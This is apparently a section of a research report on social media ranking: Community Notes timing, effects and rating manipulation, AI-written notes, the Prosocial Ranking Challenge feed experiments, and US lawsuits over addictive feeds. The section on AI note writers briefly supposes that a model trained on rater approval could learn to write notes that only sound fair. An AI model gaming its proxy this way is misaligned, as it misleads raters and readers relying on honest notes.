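When notes do appear, they are usually late. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of the widely seen false claims that ISD sampled got a visible note, and those notes took 46 hours on average to appear. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until someone writes the first note, then another 7.2 hours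 until the ratings produce a verdict.

### Sharing after a note appears

In Twitter's own A/B tests, people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it than people who saw the same post without the note. Twitter assigned people at random, so this is strong evidence that the notes caused the difference.

The effect on a post's total spread is much less clear. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reviews two analyses by the same authors. The earlier one found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, but the later one found no effect on engagement with misinformation. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) cites a finding that posts with notes calling them misleading get 37% fewer reposts than posts that contributors judged not misleading, but the two kinds of post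 may differ in many ways besides the note.

Delay could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts, 800 of them before its note appears. If the note prevents 30% of the remaining 200, it stops 60 reposts. The measured reduction would be 30% in a study that counted only reposts after the note, but 6% in one that counted them all.

Notes can also draw attention to a post. The 2025 review of community moderation reports angrier replies under posts with notes, and some accounts gained likes and followers after receiving one. On X, where the ranking score rewards predicted replies, an angry response to a note could help the post spread, although nobody seems to have measured this. But notes also make authors more likely to delete misleading posts.

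### Meta's version and notes written by AI

Meta told the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, that it first built its notes system on X's open-source algorithm (*Community Notes PAO Request*, 2025). It has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. According to Meta's help page *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, contributors must submit 10 ratings before their ratings count, and a note doesn't limit how widely a post can spread. Meta therefore uses bridging to choose the note, while its feed ranks the post as before.

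Meta has fully launched Community Notes only in the United States and has begun testing it in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board advised Meta to leave countries with repressive human rights records and weak civil societies out of the initial rollout. Agreement across a divide is poor evidence of accuracy where people can't safely publish the facts or rate notes honestly. TikTok and Google have adopted similar note systems, but as far as Selvam and colleagues know, only X and Meta have disclosed the bridging algorithms they use.

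Language models can now write notes too. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and models write notes but only people rate them, and X uses this arrangement. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), AI writers supported an 86% increase in helpful notes shown on X. Most of the AI writers' helpful notes were on posts for which no human had proposed a note.

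In a field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that 13.07% of its model's notes earned "helpful" status, compared with 18.02% of human notes. The model still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of human writers, because a minority of people write a large share of the successful notes. The comparison also disadvantages the model, since AI writers submit later and receive fewer ratings, which lowers their notes' scores.

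AI writers also lead to stronger optimization for the proxy, which is approval from both camps. X trains its own AI writer partly on feedback from raters, so the writer learns to produce notes that both camps approve of. That should usually favour clear, well-sourced notes, but a model could also learn to write notes that merely sound fair to everyone. Human raters are the main safeguard, and they would have to check the sources rather than the tone.

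### Votes that fake agreement

A bridging score is harder to game than a count of likes, because a thousand accounts with the same viewpoint add little to it. But the system estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so an attacker can fake a viewpoint by choosing how an account rates notes.

Selvam and colleagues describe an attack in two phases. The attacker first has some accounts rate existing notes as a left-wing user would, and others as a right-wing user would. All the accounts then rate the target note "helpful", and the algorithm counts this as agreement across the divide. The attacker needs to predict where each existing note falls on the political spectrum, which a small model trained on X's public data can do from the note's text. In a simulation, 100 fake accounts that each rated 100 notes covered most of the range that real users occupy.

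The researchers then calculated how many unpublished notes an attacker could push over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The ranges below depend on how extreme the fake viewpoints can be.

| Notes with a note term below | Share an attacker could publish |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| 0.40 (all unpublished notes) | 27.2–31.6% |

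Such a small attack fails on the worst notes but can succeed on many mediocre ones. Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone plans, because each account needs a verified number. These figures cover only the core model, without X's other safeguards.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose ten raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 all call a note helpful. With an average of 0.2 and the 2022 penalties, its note term is about 0.33, too low for publication. Then an eleventh rater, with a viewpoint of −1, calls it unhelpful. The model fits a trend in which the note appeals less to people further to the left, extends that trend to the right, where nobody has rated the note, and raises the note term to about 0.57. If the eleventh rater had called the note helpful, the term would have reached only 0.39.

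X has several defences against faked agreement:

- A published note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the spectrum. This would stop the note in the last example, but not an attacker with accounts on both sides.
- X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way, and can discard their ratings. This makes it risky to reuse fake accounts.
- X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low must gather more ratings.
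- Since the study, X also calculates a separate score from ratings it has solicited from contributors. If this differs too much from the ordinary score, X doesn't publish the note.

The last defence is the most promising because attackers can't choose which accounts X will ask. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts. That would cost about $3,000 per note, which would deter a prankster but probably not a government.

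### Votes that block agreement

Blocking a note takes less skill than faking support for one, because a note needs approval from both camps and either can withhold it. In the earlier example, note A falls below the threshold if five of its eight right-wing supporters change their ratings to "not helpful". It would take 45 left-wing raters to have the same effect, because the right has so few raters that each one counts for more.

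People have tried to remove notes on X by organizing votes against them. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine and gained "helpful" status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, the account that made the claim, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its status after about a day. Journalism researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another one. The timing doesn't prove that subscribers brought the note down, but the average note has only about 69 ratings, so a tiny fraction of the subscribers could have been enough.

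*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated a larger campaign, in which coordinated raters marked down good notes with a particular slant. Once these raters made up about 20% of all raters, they suppressed every targeted note and left other notes unaffected. Raters who marked down good notes of every kind made the system fail at a lower share. Recruiting a fifth of all raters would be hard, but a campaign against a single note needs far fewer people.

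Raters can also distort the results without coordinating. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found that a small group of contributors provides a disproportionate share of ratings and is considerably more polarized than contributors overall. When the researchers reran X's real algorithm with different pools of raters, it selected different notes.

Most of X's defences do little to stop raters from blocking a note, because they work by withholding notes that look suspicious. Detecting accounts that vote together can help, since X can discard their negative ratings as well as their positive ones. But subscribers who answer a single appeal on Telegram may have no history of voting together, and some may sincerely believe the note is wrong.

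## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: five alternative feeds tested for six months

Community Notes does not change the order of posts in the feed, so it provides no evidence of what would happen if a platform ranked them by something other than engagement. Outside researchers have tested this without the platforms' cooperation by paying people to install a browser extension that reorders their feeds. The largest of these tests compared five rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit, using the method of an earlier, shorter experiment on X.

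### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published the study in 2025.

Their extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored every political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic rules, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of the eight signs counted as hostile, as did about a tenth of the posts participants normally saw.

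Everyone kept their ordinary feed for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of some participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In a parallel experiment with its own control group, the extension added hostile posts that matched participants' political leanings, which raised exposure by 23%.

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% range for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06.

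Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of these shifts to about three years of the long-run rise in American polarization. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* gives the figure as "at least three years". The comparison doesn't cover how long the change lasts, since the last survey came only a day after the feeds went back to normal. Participants had reported anger and sadness while scrolling, but the effects on both were undetectable by then.

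The reported effect on engagement changed between versions of the study. In the 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version in *Science* reports that people with the cleaner feed spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

The preprint also reports that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did not get more than milder ones. A ranker that optimizes for engagement could therefore fill a feed with hostile posts just by favouring political ones.

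### From one ranker to five

In January 2024, Stray and colleagues invited researchers to enter ranking algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition with $60,000 in prizes and a panel of expert judges. They promised to test up to five winners on real users, at a cost of about $50,000 each. According to QUT's *GenAI Lab team makes the finals of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the contest drew 21 entries, nine of which became finalists.

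The organizers, led by Jonathan Stray at UC Berkeley, ended up testing three entries. They added two rankers, both built on software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google whose classifiers many websites use to moderate comments. Stray and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

When a participant opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension fetched the first 45 or 50 posts and sent their text to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the browser displayed them. The control group's posts also went through the server, which returned them unchanged. The server always took half a second to respond, so slower loading couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

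Participants were hard to find because they had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey and about 17,000 installed the extension, but many soon removed it. The final sample was the 9,386 people who kept it for at least a week, 62% of whom were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Recruitment cost over $400,000, mostly for reaching people rather than paying them for surveys.

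The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but the final survey took place in January, when nobody had used a new feed for that long. The two Jigsaw rankers had been running for a little over four months by then. Technical delays held back the other three rankers until October, and on Facebook they started only about two weeks before the presidential election.

### How each ranker chose posts

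*Uprank Bridging* only reorders posts and comments. Jigsaw's classifiers estimate how strongly a text shows each of six qualities: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The ranker averages the six estimates and puts the items with the highest averages first.

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* starts from the same average and subtracts points for nine negative qualities, including insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage. Two invented posts illustrate the difference: a tenant's angry personal story about her landlord and a local official's explanation of a housing bill. The classifiers rate the tenant's post 0.9 for moral outrage, weighted 1/18, and 0.4 each for toxicity and insult, each weighted 1/8. Her post loses 0.05 points for each of these three qualities.

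| | Tenant's story | Official's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six positive qualities | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Deduction for negative qualities | 0.15 | 0 |
| Score under Uprank Bridging | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Score under Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The tenant comes first under one ranker and second under the other. On average, each ranker moved a post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

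*Diverse Approval* comes closest to the definition of bridging behind Community Notes. It replaces every post about politics or social issues. A language model rates each possible replacement from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Republican would find it, then does the same for the average Democrat. The lower rating is the post's score, and it must be at least 3. Community Notes counts the votes of real people, but this ranker relies on the model's estimates, which its designers didn't systematically check.

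*Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict what people expect of each party. Examples from the instructions to its language model include a Democratic politician who rejects reparations for African Americans and the news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. The ranker also looks for posts in which a source the user usually agrees with takes a position she doesn't share. The idea is that people overestimate how extreme and uniform the other side is, and that a friendly source can correct this more easily than an opponent.

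*Add News* inserts posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable, without removing any existing posts. The inserted posts make up at most 15% of what the user sees. A quarter of the posts it draws on come from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. From these, it picks the posts most similar to those the platform has already shown the user, so someone whose feed is full of posts about housing gets more news about housing.

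### What the surveys found

Stray and colleagues preregistered their main analysis, which pooled all five rankers and compared them with the control group. Their polarization index uses the thermometer ratings of both parties and questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each. The dagger (†) marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Survey outcome | Effect of the new feeds (SD) |
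|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027† |
| Positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038† |
| Trust in people generally | +0.062† |
| Wellbeing | −0.003 |
| Knowledge of recent news | −0.024 |
| Empathy with the other party | +0.012 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 |

The effect on polarization is tiny and would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to the 49th. On the thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties averaged about 40 degrees and fell by 1.5. That drop alone is just short of statistical significance at the 5% level, so the evidence for a real effect comes from the whole index.

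Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier experiment on X, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth toward the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between warmth toward one's own party and the other. That gap shrank because participants warmed toward the other party and cooled toward their own by about the same amount. If half of the 1.5 degrees came from warmth toward the other party, the comparable figure is about 0.7, a third of the earlier result.

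Cooling toward one's own party lowers the index as much as warming toward opponents does. Whether that cooling counts as an improvement depends on the goal. A platform that wanted people to think better of each other would get only half of the improvement the index appears to show.

The alternative feeds had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The margin of error runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 SD, which excludes a benefit as large as the 0.060 SD that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook altogether, though the two studies asked different questions. This is discouraging for people who hoped that better ranking would make users happier, as the 2021 problem list proposed, but none of the five rankers was designed to improve wellbeing.

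The experiment had ten primary outcomes (trust was a secondary one), so chance alone could easily make one of them look significant. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by ten. The slight drop in positive experiences, the strongest finding in the surveys, would meet that strict standard, but the drop in polarization would not. Polarization was the main target of four of the five rankers, so it arguably deserves a more lenient test than an outcome picked from a list afterwards.

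### Differences between the rankers

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Positive experiences (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
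| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

All five estimates for polarization point downward, but only two are significant on their own. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that Add News works and Diverse Approval doesn't. The 95% range for Diverse Approval runs from about −0.05 to +0.02, so its true effect could be as large as that of Add News. Stray and colleagues couldn't statistically distinguish the two Jigsaw rankers either. Still, the comparison between those two suggests that demoting outrage has more effect than promoting compassion, and the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, which only moved hostile posts, is consistent with this.

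Diverse Approval was the most direct test of bridging on a feed, so its weak result is disappointing for supporters of the idea. The idea may be wrong, but there are other possible explanations. A language model may be bad at guessing what each party values. The ranker also started late, and its designers adjusted it several times during the experiment, changing its sources, the maximum age of posts and the minimum share of political content. It also replaced all political posts, including any that users had particularly wanted to see.

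Add News was the only ranker designed to make people better informed. It didn't improve their knowledge of recent news, which Stray and colleagues call surprising, but it reduced polarization more than any other ranker. That reduction is less surprising, because an earlier experiment in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side also reduced polarization slightly.

Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline in positive experiences. The survey asked whether, in the previous two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful there, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Stray and colleagues don't know why these two rankers did worse, but they suggest that bad news makes people feel bad, that people dislike seeing their preconceptions contradicted, and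 that the rankers may have removed posts people valued. The last explanation can apply only to Challenging Stereotypes, because Add News pushed other posts further down but didn't delete any.

A company that used engagement on X as a proxy to choose between Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval would launch Challenging Stereotypes, the feed that people liked less. Challenging Stereotypes increased likes, shares and other actions on X by about 0.76 a day, compared with an average of roughly 2, but its users reported worse experiences. Diverse Approval reduced actions on X by about 0.5 a day and time there by a sixth, and its users reported no significant change in their experiences. The comparison isn't exact, because the experience questions cover all three platforms together, but outsiders can rarely see both measures for the same feeds.

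### Whether engagement suffered

The paper's full title includes the claim *Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement*, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, repeats it. The main evidence is the time people kept each site open and active in their browser. Pooled over the rankers, this time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

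These pooled figures may reflect only the two Jigsaw rankers. Stray and colleagues present them as results for all five rankers, but they match the results for the Jigsaw rankers alone almost to the third decimal. The statistical model is a likely reason, because it compares people only with others who share both their enrollment date and the date their new feed started. The control group had no new feed, so the researchers gave it a hypothetical start date in September, when only the Jigsaw rankers began. That would leave no control users to compare with users of the three rankers that began in October.

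A simple average of the five separate estimates is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The directions are the same, but the gain on X is less than half as large because Diverse Approval now lowers it. The surveys used a different model, so this problem doesn't affect the polarization result.

Fractions of a minute sound trivial, but participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook in the monitored browser, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. The pooled changes therefore amount to losses of roughly 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and a gain of 11% on X. By comparison, Facebook's 2018 test of a semi-chronological feed had cost it 3% of users' time after ten days. (A note to the paper's robustness checks labels very similar figures as minutes per hour of earlier use, which would make the changes about ten times smaller. The averages in the main tables fit minutes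 a day much better.)

The combined results for the three platforms support the claim better. Total time fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, and the total number of likes, shares and other actions rose, but neither change was significant at the 5% level. The two rankers that clearly reduced polarization had even smaller effects on total time. A user could fairly say that nothing was sacrificed, but no company owns all three platforms, so a gain for X would not make up for a loss for Meta.

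Stray and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion in the text than in the title. They write that researchers can't assume every platform has already found the best possible trade-off between what is good for society and what is good for business. The increase on X supports this, but it has another possible explanation. The extension changed all three feeds at once, so some people may have left a duller Facebook feed for X. Time on Facebook hardly fell among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before their feed changed, as one would expect if people were switching to X. An experiment that changed only the X feed would show whether this switching explains the increase.

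The extension also couldn't track phone use. If someone switched from using Facebook on a laptop to using it on a phone, the experiment recorded a drop even if their total use hadn't changed. It could also have recorded an increase when longer visits on a computer merely replaced visits on a phone.

### How far to trust the results

Participants' limited exposure to the altered feeds is the best reason to think the experiment understates what ranking can do. They spent under nine minutes a day on the three altered sites, while about half said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. A platform that adopted one of these rankers would also apply it to its phone app.

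Only 3,739 people, about 40% of the sample, answered the final survey, although the researchers had planned for as many as 12,000. The researchers found no sign that people with new feeds dropped out at a different rate from the control group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but it covers only people willing to keep an extension installed for months for a few dollars.

The result may also depend on X. Among participants who hadn't used X before their feed changed, polarization fell by only 0.015 SD, which wasn't significant. That group is smaller, so the experiment was less likely to detect an effect in it. But the earlier experiment tested only X, and there is still no strong evidence that reranking Facebook or Reddit reduces polarization.

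Google Jigsaw paid for part of the work and built the classifiers for two of the five rankers, one of which produced a headline result. Some Jigsaw staff are also co-authors. However, university researchers analysed the data, and they had registered their plan for the Jigsaw rankers before those rankers started. Jigsaw's other ranker showed no significant effect on polarization, a result that a sponsor would be unlikely to want. Add News raises a similar possible conflict of interest, because Stray and one of the contest's judges helped to build it.

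The Prosocial Design Network has a library that rates design changes by the evidence for them. Its entry *Upranking Civility* rates this approach "Emergent", which seems about right for one experiment with a small effect.

### The classifiers as new proxies

All five rankers replace predicted engagement with something else that software can measure, so each depends on a new proxy. Before the experiment began, the researchers found out how easily such a proxy can fail. Jigsaw's seventh positive classifier, for nuance, was supposed to recognize comments that include several points of view, but it mostly detected comment length, so Stray and colleagues dropped it. They also dropped classifiers for profanity, flirtation and sexual content because these flagged too many constructive posts.

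A ranker using the nuance classifier would have favoured long comments, and its score would have risen as the comments got longer. The team checked for this problem and caught it. In an April 2026 lecture, Ceren Budak, who designed the study with Stray and colleagues, discussed the difficulty of constructing outcomes and the field's reliance on toxicity scores as problems for such research.

As in the 2020 experiments, too few people had the new feeds for creators to adapt to them. If Facebook adopted Uprank Bridging for everyone, page owners would soon learn that personal stories, respectful phrases and questions get posts shown to more people. A hypothetical post such as "As a mother, I respect everyone's view, but I have to ask what they are hiding from our kids" might score well on several of the six qualities while insinuating something vicious. The ranker that also subtracts points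 for fearmongering would be more likely to demote it, at least until writers learned to avoid the wording it penalizes.

Diverse Approval would face a similar problem. An attacker on Community Notes needs accounts that fake both viewpoints, but an attacker on Diverse Approval would only need a post that one language model predicts both parties would like, and he could test drafts on his own copy of the model.

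### If everyone's feed changed

Stray and colleagues accept that the effect is small but argue that it could last. They cite a review of experiments on reducing polarization that found an average effect of 5.4 degrees, mostly from one-off interventions such as a single conversation or video. Few of those interventions could reach millions of people, and it isn't clear how long their effects last. A ranking change can apply to every user indefinitely. Users tend to adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so the researchers think they measured its lasting effect on individuals.

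They expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, for two reasons. People who are less polarized like and share less polarizing content, which would improve other people's feeds too. Journalists and politicians would also write more constructive posts if those posts got more reach.

A browser extension can't test either prediction. *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a guide to the method by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), rules out experiments that need to change the feeds of whole groups together. The extension also can't reach all the posts a platform chooses from. A ranker that only reorders has to work with posts the platform's algorithm has already selected, often for engagement. Three of the five rankers avoided this limit by collecting posts from lists of accounts, but those lists supplied only a tiny fraction of the posts X or Facebook could draw on.

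Simulations can change every feed at once. In a 2023 study, Petter Törnberg and co-authors used language models to play the users of a social network under different feed algorithms. Stray and colleagues cite it among the work suggesting that other algorithms could reduce polarization. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on simulated responses, and nobody has measured how real users respond when every feed changes.

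A simple calculation gives an idea of how much depends on it. Suppose that any change in people's attitudes alters what they post and share, and that this causes a further change *f* times as large in everyone who sees it. The total effect is then

0.027 × (1 + *f* + *f*² + …) = 0.027 ÷ (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.5, the effect of the new feeds on polarization doubles to 0.054 SD. But if creators mainly learn to satisfy the classifiers while staying as divisive as before, so that each round undoes half of the previous one, *f* is −0.5 and the effect shrinks to 0.018 SD. Stray and colleagues expect a positive *f*. That is plausible for ordinary users, who have little to gain from studying a classifier, but much less certain for the publishers and parties that adapted to Facebook's 2018 formula within months.

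Researchers can also build a copy of a social network, where they control every post and feed, and invite real people to use it. Piccardi and colleagues warn that participants may behave differently because the site is unfamiliar and the people they know aren't there. The most important creators would have even less reason to take part, since their living depends on the real platforms.

### Use outside the experiment

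The clearest case of adoption is on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds and users choose among them. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky, a feed linked to Stray, by the end of August 2026. MySky gathers posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts have liked, and popular posts from elsewhere, then ranks them partly by whether they seem constructive. Anger and strong disagreement can count as constructive if they help people deal with a difference instead of provoking more reactions.

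Meta has used diverse approval as a signal for ranking comments, according to a leaked document that Stray and colleagues cite. No public evidence shows that Facebook, Reddit or X has since used a ranker like these for its main feed. X's August 2026 weights apply almost entirely to predicted behaviour. They include extra weight for replies to friends' posts, which Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, describes in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* as a way to show people less rage bait. Facebook doesn't publish its weights, so outsiders would have trouble detecting a bridging term in them.

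MySky's users chose a constructive feed, and many had presumably tired of outrage already. Their number shows that some people want such a feed, but it is weak evidence of how people on Facebook or X would react if they got one by default.

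## Lawsuits and laws on addictive feeds

American courts and state legislatures have tried to change teenagers' feeds, whether or not the teenagers want them changed. Two juries found against platforms in March 2026, Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion, and New York and California have passed laws against "addictive feeds". The trials also brought out sworn testimony and internal documents about what Meta designed its ranking to achieve.

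Two legal protections limit what courts and legislatures can do about addictive feeds. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's content moderation decisions as expression protected by the First Amendment. Plaintiffs therefore usually challenge an app's design rather than its users' posts.

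### The Los Angeles verdict

A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., or Kaley, brought the first of these cases to reach a jury in Los Angeles. She began using YouTube at age 6 and Instagram at 9, and said the apps had addicted her and worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications as features that hook young users, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Because of Section 230, the jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

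Meta argued that the plaintiff had a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube compared itself to television and said that she had spent an average of one minute a day on its short videos. But her lawyers only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, a majority of the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn users. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports damages of $6 million, with 70% of responsibility assigned to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Both companies said they would appeal. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

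The verdict is weak evidence about ranking in particular. A ranking algorithm affects people by choosing what they see, and the jurors had to disregard what people see. A chronological feed could also have autoplay and notifications. The case matters more as a test for the lawsuits that follow it. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that more than 40 states and over 1,300 school districts have sued social media companies.

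### What a New Mexico judge found about Meta's ranking

New Mexico's case against Meta had two parts. In the first, a jury decided on 24 March 2026 that the company had misled people about the risks of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. In the second, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard evidence without a jury and ruled on 6 August that the platforms were a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that endangers public health or safety.

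The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) concludes that Meta optimizes its recommendations for engagement and time spent. The judge relied partly on testimony from Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness on social media algorithms, that Meta does this for all users, including teenagers. An internal presentation from June 2023 stated that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Facebook had publicly conceded five years earlier that it overvalued time spent.

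That line from the presentation could mean that Meta gave engagement more weight for teenagers, or only that teenagers engage more, which makes the engagement terms larger even if the weights are the same. Meta's rankings also use other inputs, such as the predicted survey answers it described for Facebook Reels in January 2026. There is good evidence that engagement dominated teenagers' feeds, but it isn't enough to determine the ranking formula.

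Other documents concern the features around the feed:

- A 2018 report described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like", according to several witnesses.
- A presentation from May 2020 contained a diagram in which fewer notifications led to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent.
- A presentation from August 2022 estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use.

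Meta was therefore measuring signs of harm while its ranking was still optimized for engagement. Narayanan testified that Meta commonly judged changes by very short experiments, the practice that misled Facebook and YouTube about their quality terms. He suggested that Meta could ask users more often what they value, measure long-term value, and give more weight to safety, wellbeing or education.

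The ruling also covers a recommender that suggests people instead of posts. In a 2019 internal assessment of inappropriate contact with children on Instagram, 26% of the accounts that the app recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. An employee wrote in a 2020 chat, a weaker source than a study, that People You May Know was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke the rules. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, told the court that the product is "very good at connecting people with interests", including an interest in little girls. In these cases, the system may have predicted correctly whom an adult would want to follow, but recommending those accounts was dangerous.

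The evidence on harm to mental health is less direct. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, estimated that 1 in 10 New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they wouldn't have had without social media. He based this on the medical literature and a 2023 state survey, adjusting for other factors the survey recorded. But Allcott and colleagues found that non-experimental estimates could differ unpredictably from the experimental result. Ward's figure also covers social media as a whole, and the judge accepted that Meta shares the blame with Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. The ruling is therefore much stronger evidence of what Meta optimized than of how much damage the ranking did.

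### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

New Mexico judge Biedscheid called Meta's platforms a public nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement" (quoted in *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. For five years, Meta must also limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram and restrict notifications. The limit is 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and Meta must also hide like counts (Moon, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026).

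The judge ordered no change to Meta's ranking. The blog post *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026) quotes a paragraph of the ruling that grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), the judge repeatedly gave Section 230 and the First Amendment as his reasons. He also declined to restrict infinite scroll and autoplay. He wrote that features used across the industry need action from lawmakers or the executive branch, and that changing them at one company could put it at an unreasonable disadvantage (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

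The judge rejected Section 230 as a defence because the state was suing over design, but then let it limit the remedy, which the blog post describes as strange. The two positions can be reconciled, because a payment for past harm doesn't dictate how Meta arranges posts, but an order to rank them differently would.

The $567 million payment gives Meta only an indirect reason to change its ranking, because the amount does not depend on whether the feed later gets better or worse. The threat of further lawsuits is a stronger incentive, at least if juries can tell a better feed from a worse one. Meta said it would appeal.

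### Meta's settlement with the states

A federal trial began in Oakland, California, in August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing features to addict children and hiding the danger. Meta had tried to stop the case with an early appeal, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said it had no jurisdiction at that stage. The court reasoned that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

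Meta settled for up to $18 billion in the trial's second week, without admitting wrongdoing. The deal, which needed the court's approval, covers 48 states. According to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*, the deal leaves out New Mexico, which had already won its own case, and Florida, whose attorney general considered the terms too weak. Meta will pay a guaranteed $12.7 billion or so over ten years. The rest depends on whether rival platforms adopt similar protections and meet related payment conditions. The full amount is about 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

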